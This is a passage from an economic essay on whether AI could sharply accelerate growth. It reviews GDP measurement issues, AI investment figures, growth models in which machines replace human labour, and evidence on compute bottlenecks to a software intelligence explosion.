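The gains missing from the statistics would have to be enormous to change this conclusion, though. If true growth had been 4% a year for fifty years while the statistics recorded 2%, Americans would now be 2.6 times as well off as their measured income suggests. Free maps and videos would have to be worth more to them than all their food, housing and medical care combined. Statisticians also missed much of the value of antibiotics and electric light, so measurement error could explain the lack of a recorded speed-up only if the error had grown.

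Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, makes a deeper criticism that surveys of free goods cannot resolve. Real growth is the average growth rate of the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much food, so as it becomes abundant they spend a growing share of their money on music. Measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though people have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and music as well.

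Baumol's quartets also dragged down growth, but there the slowdown reflected a real limit on how much better off people could become. In Trammell's example, the economy with lower growth is the better one to live in. If the quartets later disappear, GDP falls again, leaving the economy with the same food it would have had anyway but a permanently lower figure for its output. Real GDP therefore depends on how an economy reached its current output as well as on what it now produces. This problem is absent only if everybody has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they are, which is plainly false.

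A second example, more directly relevant to computing, is an endless series of goods, each of which is at first impossibly expensive, then affordable, and finally free and unlimited. Digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* have already reached the last stage. Nobody spends a fortune on more copies, because readers have moved on to new books, which are still scarce. In Trammell's model, production of every good eventually explodes, yet measured growth stays constant forever. Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

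GDP tracks prosperity well between countries and from one decade to the next. Trammell argues that this tells us little about how well it compares two possible futures for the same country, or its actual past with one without computers. This weakens the 2% line as evidence that computers changed little, but it doesn't show that they changed a lot, because Trammell gives examples without estimating the size of the effect. The index problem also doesn't affect simple counts of physical things. Houses, steel and electricity did not start doubling every few years in rich countries when computers arrived, and such counts could test a prediction that AI will make them do so.

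The argument also affects forecasts. Trammell thinks full automation is probable and could make growth millions of times faster than today's, but he still sees about a 50% chance that measured growth never exceeds ten times its present rate. Two thirds of that probability comes from the chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently holds down GDP.

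### AI in the national accounts

By 2025, AI investment had become conspicuous in the US national accounts. Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP in the first half of that year and 92% of GDP growth. The 92% figure was widely quoted, usually without Furman's qualification that, without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more, perhaps making up about half of the difference.

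A later estimate, in Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), is much smaller. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare its actual path with one without the data centre boom. Building the data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, less than two months of ordinary growth. Most of the equipment is imported, and spending on imports does not add to American output. The effect rises to about 0.6% when it includes extra spending by shareholders, whose shares gained value during the boom. Furman warns that much of this could vanish if share prices fell, and that the estimate comes from a single model. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics, in its *US AI Tracker* (2026), put the boost from AI spending at 0.4 percentage points in 2025 and expected a similar boost in 2026.

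These are effects of spending on AI, and a hotel-building boom would have similar ones. Whether AI makes workers more productive is a separate question, and the evidence on it is thin. Furman sees signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large", and leaves them out of the estimate. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, starts from recent growth in output per hour of roughly 2.5%, which would be a marked improvement on the average since 2007. The improvement disappears after the paper adjusts for the business cycle, including how intensively firms were using the workers and machines they already had.

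*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve study using data up to about June 2026, similarly concludes that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far. The economists think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The average effect across all firms would therefore be small even if AI were transforming the few that rely on it, much as the statistics of 1987 gave little sign of the productivity gains computers would bring ten years later.

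## Can the economy be modelled as mostly computation?

Past computers did a narrow range of tasks, so we cannot learn much from their record about machines that could do nearly everything. Several economists have instead built growth models in which machines do all the work, or all the thinking, and calculated how fast output would grow. Their results range from output doubling every few weeks to no lasting acceleration. Most of that spread comes from how each model treats physical work.

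### Workers that get cheaper like computers

One of the earliest of these models dates from about 2001. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, started from a textbook growth model and added computers to it:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. They add up to only 0.77, so doubling all three inputs less than doubles output, as one would expect if another input, such as land, is fixed.

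Labour is then split into L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them. A unit of U costs the same as an ordinary computer, and computer prices halve every two years. While computers are expensive, nobody builds any U and the economy behaves normally. Once they are cheap enough, firms buy machine workers in whatever numbers they want. Steady growth before and after the switch is

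before: g = (g_A + α·g_H + γ·h) / (1 − β − γ)

after: g = (g_A + (α + γ)·h) / (1 − α − β − γ)

where g_A is the growth of general technology (1% a year), g_H is the growth of the human population (1.5%), and h is the rate at which computers get cheaper (34.7%, the continuous rate for a price that halves every two years). Before the switch, the economy grows at 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. Afterwards it grows at 45% and doubles in 18 months.

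The 45% growth rate depends on how fast computer prices fall. If they halved every four years instead of every two, growth after the switch would be 25%. If they stopped falling, it would be 4.3%, no faster than before the switch, even though machines could do every job. So nearly all of the acceleration comes from assuming that the price of a machine worker falls as fast as the price of a chip. That is plausible for a worker who only thinks, but Hanson's machines also do physical jobs, with android bodies where necessary, and motors and gearboxes have never halved in price every two years.

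Hanson also tried a version in which people keep a fifth of labour's weight, perhaps because customers like being served by a human. The doubling time rises only from 18 months to 27. If people kept half, the same formula would give about four years. The slowdown is mild because the model has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1, so enough computation can always make up for a shortage of human labour.

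Hanson called these parameters conservative, and they are in one respect, because general technology improves no faster after the switch than before. But the model assumes that new capital appears instantly and never wears out. The result is also very sensitive to the exponents. Raising them by a fifth, while lowering technology growth to keep the starting point the same, cuts the new doubling time to under six months. In another variant, where technology improves with accumulated production, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months after machines take over less than 4% of labour's weight. Machines have taken over far more human work than that since 1900 without any such effect, so this variant can't be right as it stands. Hanson used it only to show how dramatic such models can get.

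The paper also mentions Hanson's projection from economic history that world output would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, with large uncertainty. World output still takes about two decades to double.

### An economy of copied brains

Hanson later described the machine workers as brain emulations, or "ems". Each em would be a computer model of a particular human brain, scanned in enough detail to think and behave like the original. *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) explains why Hanson expects ems to speed up growth so much. Farming societies could easily add people and tools, but they ran short of good land. Industrial societies can build machines quickly, but they can't produce skilled workers any faster than people grow up and learn. In an em economy, a factory that makes computers would also be making workers. Labour and capital would grow together without either running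 into diminishing returns, and output might double in a month or less until raw materials and land became scarce.

Doubling a city's population today raises output per person by about 10%, but it also raises congestion costs per person by 34%, which helps limit how large cities get. Hanson expects most ems (emulated human brains) to live in a few enormous cities because they could meet over data links without travelling. However, their computers, cooling equipment and spare parts would presumably still arrive by road.

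In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson settled on a doubling time of one month. He supports this with the sequence of past eras and with 3D printers that can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. These assumptions are rather generous, because the remaining parts are the difficult ones, including motors and electronics made in large, specialised factories.

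The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for the economics website Econlib. He wrote that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth, from zoning rules to natural resources and suitable locations, and that people, working at their usual pace, would have to do any crucial task that ems did badly. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate of the world economy.

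Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. People eventually overcame the obstacles that delayed those eras. Caplan answered, again on Econlib (2016), that for the economy to double monthly, people would have to overcome bottlenecks at an accelerating rate, since bigger and faster changes run into more of them. He put the chance of such growth, given that ems exist, at no more than one in a million.

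Hanson and Caplan don't seem to disagree about the model. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that Caplan appeared to accept that standard growth models can yield far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. Caplan objects that nobody designed those models for such a situation. A probability of one in a million seems far too confident for an argument that consists mainly of a list of obstacles. But Caplan is right that past transitions are a poor answer to a question about speed. A year-long planning dispute is a nuisance in an economy that doubles every 15 years, but if the economy doubled every month, output would have to double twelve times during the dispute.

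### Enough compute for every task

Hanson's economy still has several inputs. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reduced them to people and compute. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, describes the amount of each type of work as

X = L + Q/c

where L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the compute, and c is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human labour. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the state in which c is finite for every type of work. It may be enormous for some of them, but enough compute can do anything. The other main assumption is that the total amount of compute grows without limit.

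Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it to grow without limit. This is broader than the usual meaning, because it includes work that never caps output but keeps getting more expensive. In a CES function, every input is a bottleneck in this sense at any finite σ. Restrepo's likely examples are food, shelter, energy, infrastructure, deliveries, science, decision-making and national security. Other work is supplementary, which means the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality, court judgments and academic economics.

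From here the argument is short. Suppose people do all the plumbing while machines do everything else. As compute grows, the rest of the economy expands and an extra hour of plumbing becomes more and more valuable. However much compute a machine needs to do the plumbing, that hour will eventually be worth more than the compute. So machines end up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, and if all work is of that kind, output becomes

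Y = A × (total compute + the compute that would replace all human labour)

The human term stays roughly fixed while compute grows, so output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. If machines also do research, output growth is multiplied by 1 + 1/θ, where θ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Even then, output would grow explosively only if compute did. For example, if compute grows at 20% a year and θ is 2, output would grow at 30% a year.

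"Eventually" could be a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for the world's computing capacity in early 2023 and 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. Matching eight billion brains would therefore take 80,000 to 8 million times the 2023 capacity, or 16 to 23 doublings. That is 33 to 46 years at one doubling every two years, and about half as long at one a year. But c need not be close to what a brain uses, and better algorithms reduce it. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report that better algorithms for language models between 2014 and 2023 were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

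They doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year around 2000 but by 4% a year in 2015–2018, though the graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They also point out that shortages of materials such as rare earths could limit growth, however capable AI becomes. Restrepo's result requires AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as workers.

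Restrepo explicitly assumes that computers can do physical work by controlling machines, and where necessary Q stands for a bundle of compute and energy that does both mental and physical work. This assumption matters more than any other in the paper, since most of the examples of bottleneck work are at least partly physical. The evidence that Q will keep growing quickly comes from chips. If the bundle also contains power stations and robot arms, their supply must grow quickly too, and the history of chips does not show that it will.

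### Adding work that compute cannot do

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), Marc Bara of the ESADE business school in Barcelona changes this part of the model, dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers handle logic and arithmetic easily but need far more computation for perception and movement, which are easy for people. Bara therefore gives physical tasks a much higher c, and in some cases an infinite one.

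If compute has a ceiling, people can keep a physical task because automating it would take more compute than will ever exist. If compute grows forever, people eventually keep only the tasks that no amount of compute can do. In Bara's numerical example, physical work needs ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows by 22% a year. Machines can then do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. The inputs are very rough, but the example shows how a limit that is temporary in theory can last for many decades.

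If people keep the physical work, output in Bara's model grows at

g = (1 − b)·g_Q + b·(g_L + g_E)

where b is the weight of physical work, g_Q is the growth of compute, g_L is the growth of the workforce, and g_E is the growth of physical workers' productivity. Suppose that b is one half, compute grows at 20% a year, the workforce is constant and its productivity grows at 2%. Output then grows at 11% and doubles in a little over six years. In Restrepo's model the same compute would double output in three and a half years.

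Physical work is a soft constraint in this formula because σ is again 1. With any σ below 1, growth would gradually fall back towards 2%, the rate at which physical work improves. Bara's model is therefore better at showing who earns the income than how tightly physical work could limit growth.

Measuring physical work in compute is also odd, because no number of chips can carry a mattress upstairs without a machine to lift it. Strictly speaking, c is infinite for every physical task unless robots count as compute.

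### Instructions and physical action

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, avoid this problem by giving physical action an input of its own. They argue that all production requires both a physical action, which uses energy, and a set of instructions for carrying it out, which is information. This gives

Y = F(hardware, software)

Hardware here includes machines, computers and human muscle, while software includes computer programs and human thought. Within each category, people and machines can replace one another, as when a digger replaces a man with a spade or a program replaces a bookkeeper. But hardware and software are complements, with σ between 0 and 1, because digging a trench takes physical work as well as a plan.

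If instructions become unlimited while hardware stays the same, output per unit of hardware rises only to a finite limit, which the paper writes as F(1, ∞). Under the infinite-software formula, unlimited instructions double output once if all instructions, human and digital, earn half of income and σ is 0.5. Afterwards, output grows only as fast as hardware.

The three economists expect growth to become roughly ten times as fast. Human thought is the part of software that people can't multiply at will. Once programs can replace it, people can copy them almost for free onto every available computer, and investment in hardware alone can keep the economy growing. For example, suppose that physical capital is worth three times yearly output, a country invests a quarter of its output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by about 3.3% a year. If abundant software doubles what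 the same capital produces, a quarter of output buys twice as much new capital, and the capital stock grows by about 11.7% a year. If output grows at the same rate as capital, it doubles in about six years instead of 21.

This requires machines to replace human muscle as well as human thought. It also requires cheap energy and materials, which the paper assumes are free and unlimited. Another difficulty is that hardware is measured by physical action, while GDP measures value. An effective drug may take no more physical action to manufacture than a useless one. Growiec and colleagues would count the improvement as software, which is reasonable, but it is not obvious why there should be a low limit on the value that better instructions can add to a given amount of action, or what that limit is.

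Their distinction fits the recent past. From the 1980s, the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year and its capacity for two-way telecommunication by 28%, while world output took 20 to 30 years to double. In their accounts for the United States from 1968 to 2019, software grew faster than hardware throughout. Human skills contributed most to growth, followed by digital software.

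### How much work is only thinking?

The share of jobs that people can do entirely from home gives a rough idea of how much work a computer could do without a body. Early in the Covid pandemic, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated this share for the United States, ruling out occupations in which people spend their days outdoors or operating heavy machinery, for instance. They found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. The share of such jobs is lower in poorer countries.

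Labour earns about two thirds of American output, so remote-capable jobs account for roughly 31% of it, close to the third that Jones and Tonetti assumed for cognitive work. Making all of this work unlimited would raise output by about as much as in their calculation. The 31% leaves out a lot of cognitive work, because surgeons and site engineers also spend much of their time deciding what to do. It also includes jobs that only partly consist of handling information. A salesperson can work from home, for example, but the client may be paying for someone to hold responsible if things go wrong.

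Some sceptics go further and argue that human thinking has never been the main constraint on growth, but only one bottleneck among many, alongside scientific instruments, mines, power stations and factories. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, yet people can now do vastly more because they have better tools and use them to make still better ones. Computers have been superhuman at arithmetic and storage for decades, but growth in world output fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Many important machines also have little room to improve. Electric motors, pumps and power lines, for example, are already around 90% efficient.

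These observations are evidence against the idea that a better mind would be enough by itself, but they are weaker evidence against the growth models. Individual brains may not have improved in the last 20,000 years, but there are far more people now and many of them spend their lives inventing things, so the total amount of thinking has grown enormously along with the tools. The efficiency of a motor also doesn't limit the number of motors. If machine workers could build and install more of them, output could keep growing without any motor getting better.

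### Is information taking over the economy?

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) looks for signs in the data that information is starting to replace other inputs. It models the economy as a combination of slowly growing labour and rapidly improving "information capital". In this model, growth can take off only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is above 1.

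When σ is above 1, information capital gradually takes over, and output ends up proportional to it. The economy then uses information capital to produce more information capital, which keeps improving. If it improves by 10% a year, the growth rate itself rises by 10% a year and so doubles about every seven years. Nordhaus simulated this with σ at 1.25 and a constant workforce, and growth went off the chart after about 70 years. (Restrepo's economy avoids such an explosion because its compute grows at a rate fixed from outside. If people bought compute out of output while chips got cheaper, its growth would accelerate too.)

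Nordhaus derived several tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015:

| What should be happening if information is taking over | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, and hard to distinguish from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | Peaked in the 1950s; total factor productivity grew 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
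| Capital earns a rising share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, mostly through intellectual property; the share of computers had lately fallen | Positive |
| Productivity outside information technology is speeding up, which would reveal gains that official statistics miss | No broad increase | Negative |

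Even the positive results imply that a singularity is decades away. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, when capital earns about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100. In a separate test covering 89 categories of goods and services since 1929, consumers spent a slightly smaller share of their money on the things whose prices fell fastest. This slows growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

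Newer figures do not change the conclusion much. The recent estimates of σ that Jones and Tonetti cite are all below 1, which would make the ambiguous result negative. The recent pickup in American productivity disappears after CSIS adjusts for the business cycle. The clearest change is the surge in AI investment, which should raise information capital's share of the total.

Nordhaus's tests would detect a gradual takeover, but they could easily miss a sudden one. In Hanson's simplest model, computers carry a weight of 2% and the economy grows at a steady 4.3% until machine workers become worth buying. An economist applying the tests the year before would find almost no sign of the change. Hanson's more gradual version, in which machines take over one type of job after another, would give some warning, but perhaps not much. In one example, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to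 three quarters in four years. So the results are good evidence that information was not taking over by 2015, but weaker evidence about what would happen after a large advance in AI.

### When the approximation is fair

Treating compute as the main input is already reasonable for some activities. Writing software, proving theorems and checking contracts all use information to produce more information, and the physical equipment they need is mostly computers. A model like Restrepo's could describe these activities well even if it failed for the economy as a whole.

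A model of the economy as mostly computation has to include robots if it is to describe the whole economy, and the cost of their bodies soon limits how fast they get cheaper. Suppose that a robot's computer and body each make up half of its price at first. The computer halves in price every two years, and the body gets 5% cheaper each year. After ten years, the robot costs about a third of what it did, and the body accounts for 95% of the price. As in the Baumol effect, the part that improves slowly comes to dominate the cost, so the robot's price then falls at close to 5% a year, however quickly chips improve.

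Hanson's formula shows what this does to growth. The table keeps all the original parameters, including ordinary computers that halve in price every two years, and changes only how fast machine workers get cheaper:

| Yearly fall in the price of a machine worker (continuous rate) | Growth of output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 34.7%, the same as computers | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 10% | 18% | 3.8 years |
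| 5% | 13% | 5.4 years |
| 0% | 7% | 9.4 years |

Growth is faster than the original 4.3% in every row, so the computational models may well be right that machine workers would speed up the economy. But the trend in computing gives a good estimate of the size of the speed-up only if robots, and the energy and materials they need, get cheaper almost as fast as chips do. Otherwise the pace depends mainly on how quickly physical capital can reproduce itself, which *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* treats as the limit on growth once machines have replaced human labour.

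The doubling times in the table are also probably too short, because Hanson's model assumes that factories are built instantly and holds σ at 1. If σ were lower, any input that people could not increase along with the robots would slow growth further.

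## How far does faster computing speed up research?

In Hanson's model, machine workers speed up the economy while general technology keeps improving by 1% a year. If some of these workers did research, technology could improve faster, and this is the most plausible way for a one-off gain in computing speed to produce a lasting increase in growth. A steady flow of better seeds, motors and building methods would raise the output from the scarce inputs that would otherwise limit the rest of the economy.

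How much growth faster computing would add depends on how quickly good ideas run out and how much of research computers can speed up.

### Diminishing returns to research

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the growth of technology to the effort that goes into it. A common form is

growth of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplication, since twenty teams working on the same problem don't get twenty times as far as one. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. If β is positive, each advance makes the next one of the same percentage harder to find.

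For technology to grow at a steady rate, research effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. This gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. It is the number of times technology eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how quickly research gets harder. American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any increase in growth. Chipmakers needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of their chips. Across the economy, the growth produced by a given amount of research halved about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to hold growth steady.

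Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by 5.3% a year. Output per person grows by about 1.7%, so the return to research is roughly 0.32. If AI multiplied research effort by ten overnight, and effort then kept growing at 5.3% a year, growth in output per person would jump from 1.7% to 17%, assuming λ is 1. But researchers would use up the easier discoveries faster, so growth would halve in a little over two years and fall to 3.4% after eleven. In the long run, growth would return to 1.7%, and the lasting gain would be a level effect, with people about twice as rich as they would otherwise have been (10^0.32 is 2.1).

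Growth stays higher only if research effort keeps growing at a higher rate. If research effort doubled every two years, as computing power has, a return of 0.32 would give growth of 11% a year and a doubling time of a little over six years. Research effort could grow that fast only if research needed nothing except computing, which is close to true in some fields and far from true in others.

### Mathematics and software

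Research usually runs in a loop. A researcher has an idea, tests it, and uses the result to choose the next one. If the test is a computation, faster computing can speed up the whole loop.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of every finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, working under the company's staff, produced the checked version in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. Software work has sped up in a similar way. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated the Bun project's roughly 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

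Both jobs suited machines unusually well. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step with no wait for a referee, and the old version of a program shows what the new one should do. Both jobs also translated finished work, so nobody had to discover the answer.

AI has since made discoveries too. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. After an upgrade, a stronger model began to solve, one after another, questions that the staff had long thought about. Pachocki thinks a similar run of discoveries could conceivably begin in research on training AI models as soon as 2027. That field relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but its researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

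In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that machines should make the fastest progress where they can easily check their own results. They expect rapid gains in mathematics and software, and perhaps in computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields. Those fields make up more of the economy. Software is only a few per cent of output, and a mathematical proof doesn't directly produce goods such as housing.

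### Waiting for cells to grow

Most laboratory science has to wait for something physical to happen. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known estimate of how much AI could still speed it up in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He guessed that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100, a speed-up of about ten times.

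The case for such a large factor is that a small number of people make a large share of the major discoveries, often years after those discoveries became possible. Biologists knew in the 1980s of the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took about 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. With more good researchers, the field might have seen this sooner.

Faster computing may speed up research only so far, because cells divide and animals age at their own pace, however fast a scientist thinks. Useful data are scarce, living systems are hard to predict, and human rules, including those for drug trials, add delays. Many experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones. Amodei therefore doubted that biologists could make a century of progress in one year, which would require too many things to work the first time. But he was open to a thousand years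 of progress in five to ten years. Laboratories can run many experiments at once, so they can increase the amount of work much more than they can shorten each round of experiments.

The estimate is a guess by the head of an AI company, and the tenfold speed-up would be harder to achieve than it looks. By Amdahl's law, unavoidable waiting can take up no more than a tenth of the present schedule, unless better-chosen experiments reduce the number of rounds. Diminishing returns make the speed-up harder still. Human research effort would have grown over those 50 to 100 years, and under the idea production function with λ at 1, reaching the same level of knowledge takes the same total effort. If effort would otherwise have doubled every 13 years, fitting 50 years of progress into 5 requires an average of 50 times today's research effort, and fitting 100 years into 10 requires nearly 400 times.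 Data centres might well supply 50 times as much thinking, but labs would find it harder to get 50 times as many mice and microscopes.

### Are chips and researchers substitutes?

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and biology in how much faster computing speeds it up. Its experiments run on computers, but large experiments can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. It is also the best-measured case, because several companies now publish figures on how much AI helps them build more AI.

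AI research uses chips to run experiments and, increasingly, to run the AI researchers themselves, so these two uses compete for the same chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

Suppose that AI became as good as human researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would write still better software. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when this loop would keep accelerating. The answer depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers:

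| Compute and researchers | What a self-sustaining acceleration needs |
|---|---|
| Good substitutes (σ above 1) | λ/β above 1 |
| In between (σ equal to 1) | (1 − γ) × λ/β above 1, where γ is the weight of compute |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β below 0, so that each discovery makes the next one easier |

The last condition is very hard to meet. If it held, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. A σ below 1 therefore nearly rules out an acceleration based on software alone.

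To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared how much compute each company used per employee with the relative prices of compute and labor. This gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes. When they instead assumed that the input that matters is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, the estimate fell to −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

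The two answers differ because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow a thousandfold. An experiment at that scale then costs a hundred times as much. Over the same period, the companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. That shift is consistent with either answer, depending on whether the price used is that of a unit of compute or of a large experiment. In the first case, the companies spent more on something that had become cheaper, which suggests it can replace staff. In the second, they spent more on something whose price had risen even faster than wages, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

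The data can't show which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, one part research to three parts training, and applied it to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would do no harm, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the estimate based on large experiments, which in effect assumes that the number of such experiments never changed.

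### Forethought's case for a late bottleneck

A possible reply is that even a σ below 1 might leave a great deal of room. The research group Forethought makes this argument about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Compute and researchers have equal weight in its calculation, so the ceilings are the ones that the infinite-software formula gives for an input with half of all income:

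| σ between compute and researchers | Fastest possible software progress, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |

Epoch AI, another research group, took an elasticity of about 0.7 from American manufacturing and concluded that any intelligence explosion would soon stall. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) objects that AI research is unlike manufacturing because researchers can test ideas on small models, stop unpromising runs early and look for methods that need fewer large experiments. Most economic estimates also come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer or faster.

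Forethought also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Over the past decade, the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size. Algorithms have kept improving anyway. This is hard to square with an elasticity near zero, even if, as a sceptic could argue, only experiments near the size of the largest models count and these grow along with the models.

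It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so part of the past decade's progress may have depended on those runs getting larger. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms stop helping once they outpace the compute available for training.

Forethought's preferred range for σ is 0.83 to 1, where it expects compute to become a bottleneck only late, though that depends on what counts as late. With a thousand times as much research labour and the same chips, the CES formula gives a 32-fold speed-up at σ = 1 but about 10-fold at 0.83. With 100,000 times as much labour, it gives 316-fold and 20-fold. Even the lower figures are large speed-ups, but none of these figures allow for ideas getting harder to find. Forethought puts the chance of an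 explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. It defines an explosion as software gains equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, with no new hardware.

### When the feedback sustains itself

Companies can add chips as their AI improves, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. In an April 2026 working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek treat research sectors as a network in which progress in one helps the others, and add the loop through economic output. In their model, growth can accelerate even if no single loop is strong enough by itself. For example, if the software loop returned 60% of each gain and the revenue loop another 50%, the total would be 110%, and each round of gains would be larger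 than the last.

The loop through revenue is slower because it depends on chip manufacturing. In January 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that shortages of components such as memory chips were limiting how fast AI could accelerate (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He expected something else to be in short supply later. Companies also have to divide their chips between training new models and serving customers, and they share less of their research than they used to.

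Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested the software loop alone. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort that goes into them have both been roughly tripling each year, which puts the return to research at about 1, three times as high as in the American economy. In past data, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency was worth about 0.065 points on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

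The best available estimate is that productivity rises 9% for each point of improvement in AI models. It is based on a 16-point gain between two Claude models, the earlier one from February 2025, and a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a gain of about two times in its own survey, which would lower the estimate to 4% per point. Both surveys asked people to judge their own productivity, and METR (2026) notes that both came with strong advice to be cautious. On these figures, the loop was not yet sustaining itself. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the whole period is a poor guide to whether the next few points will pass the threshold.

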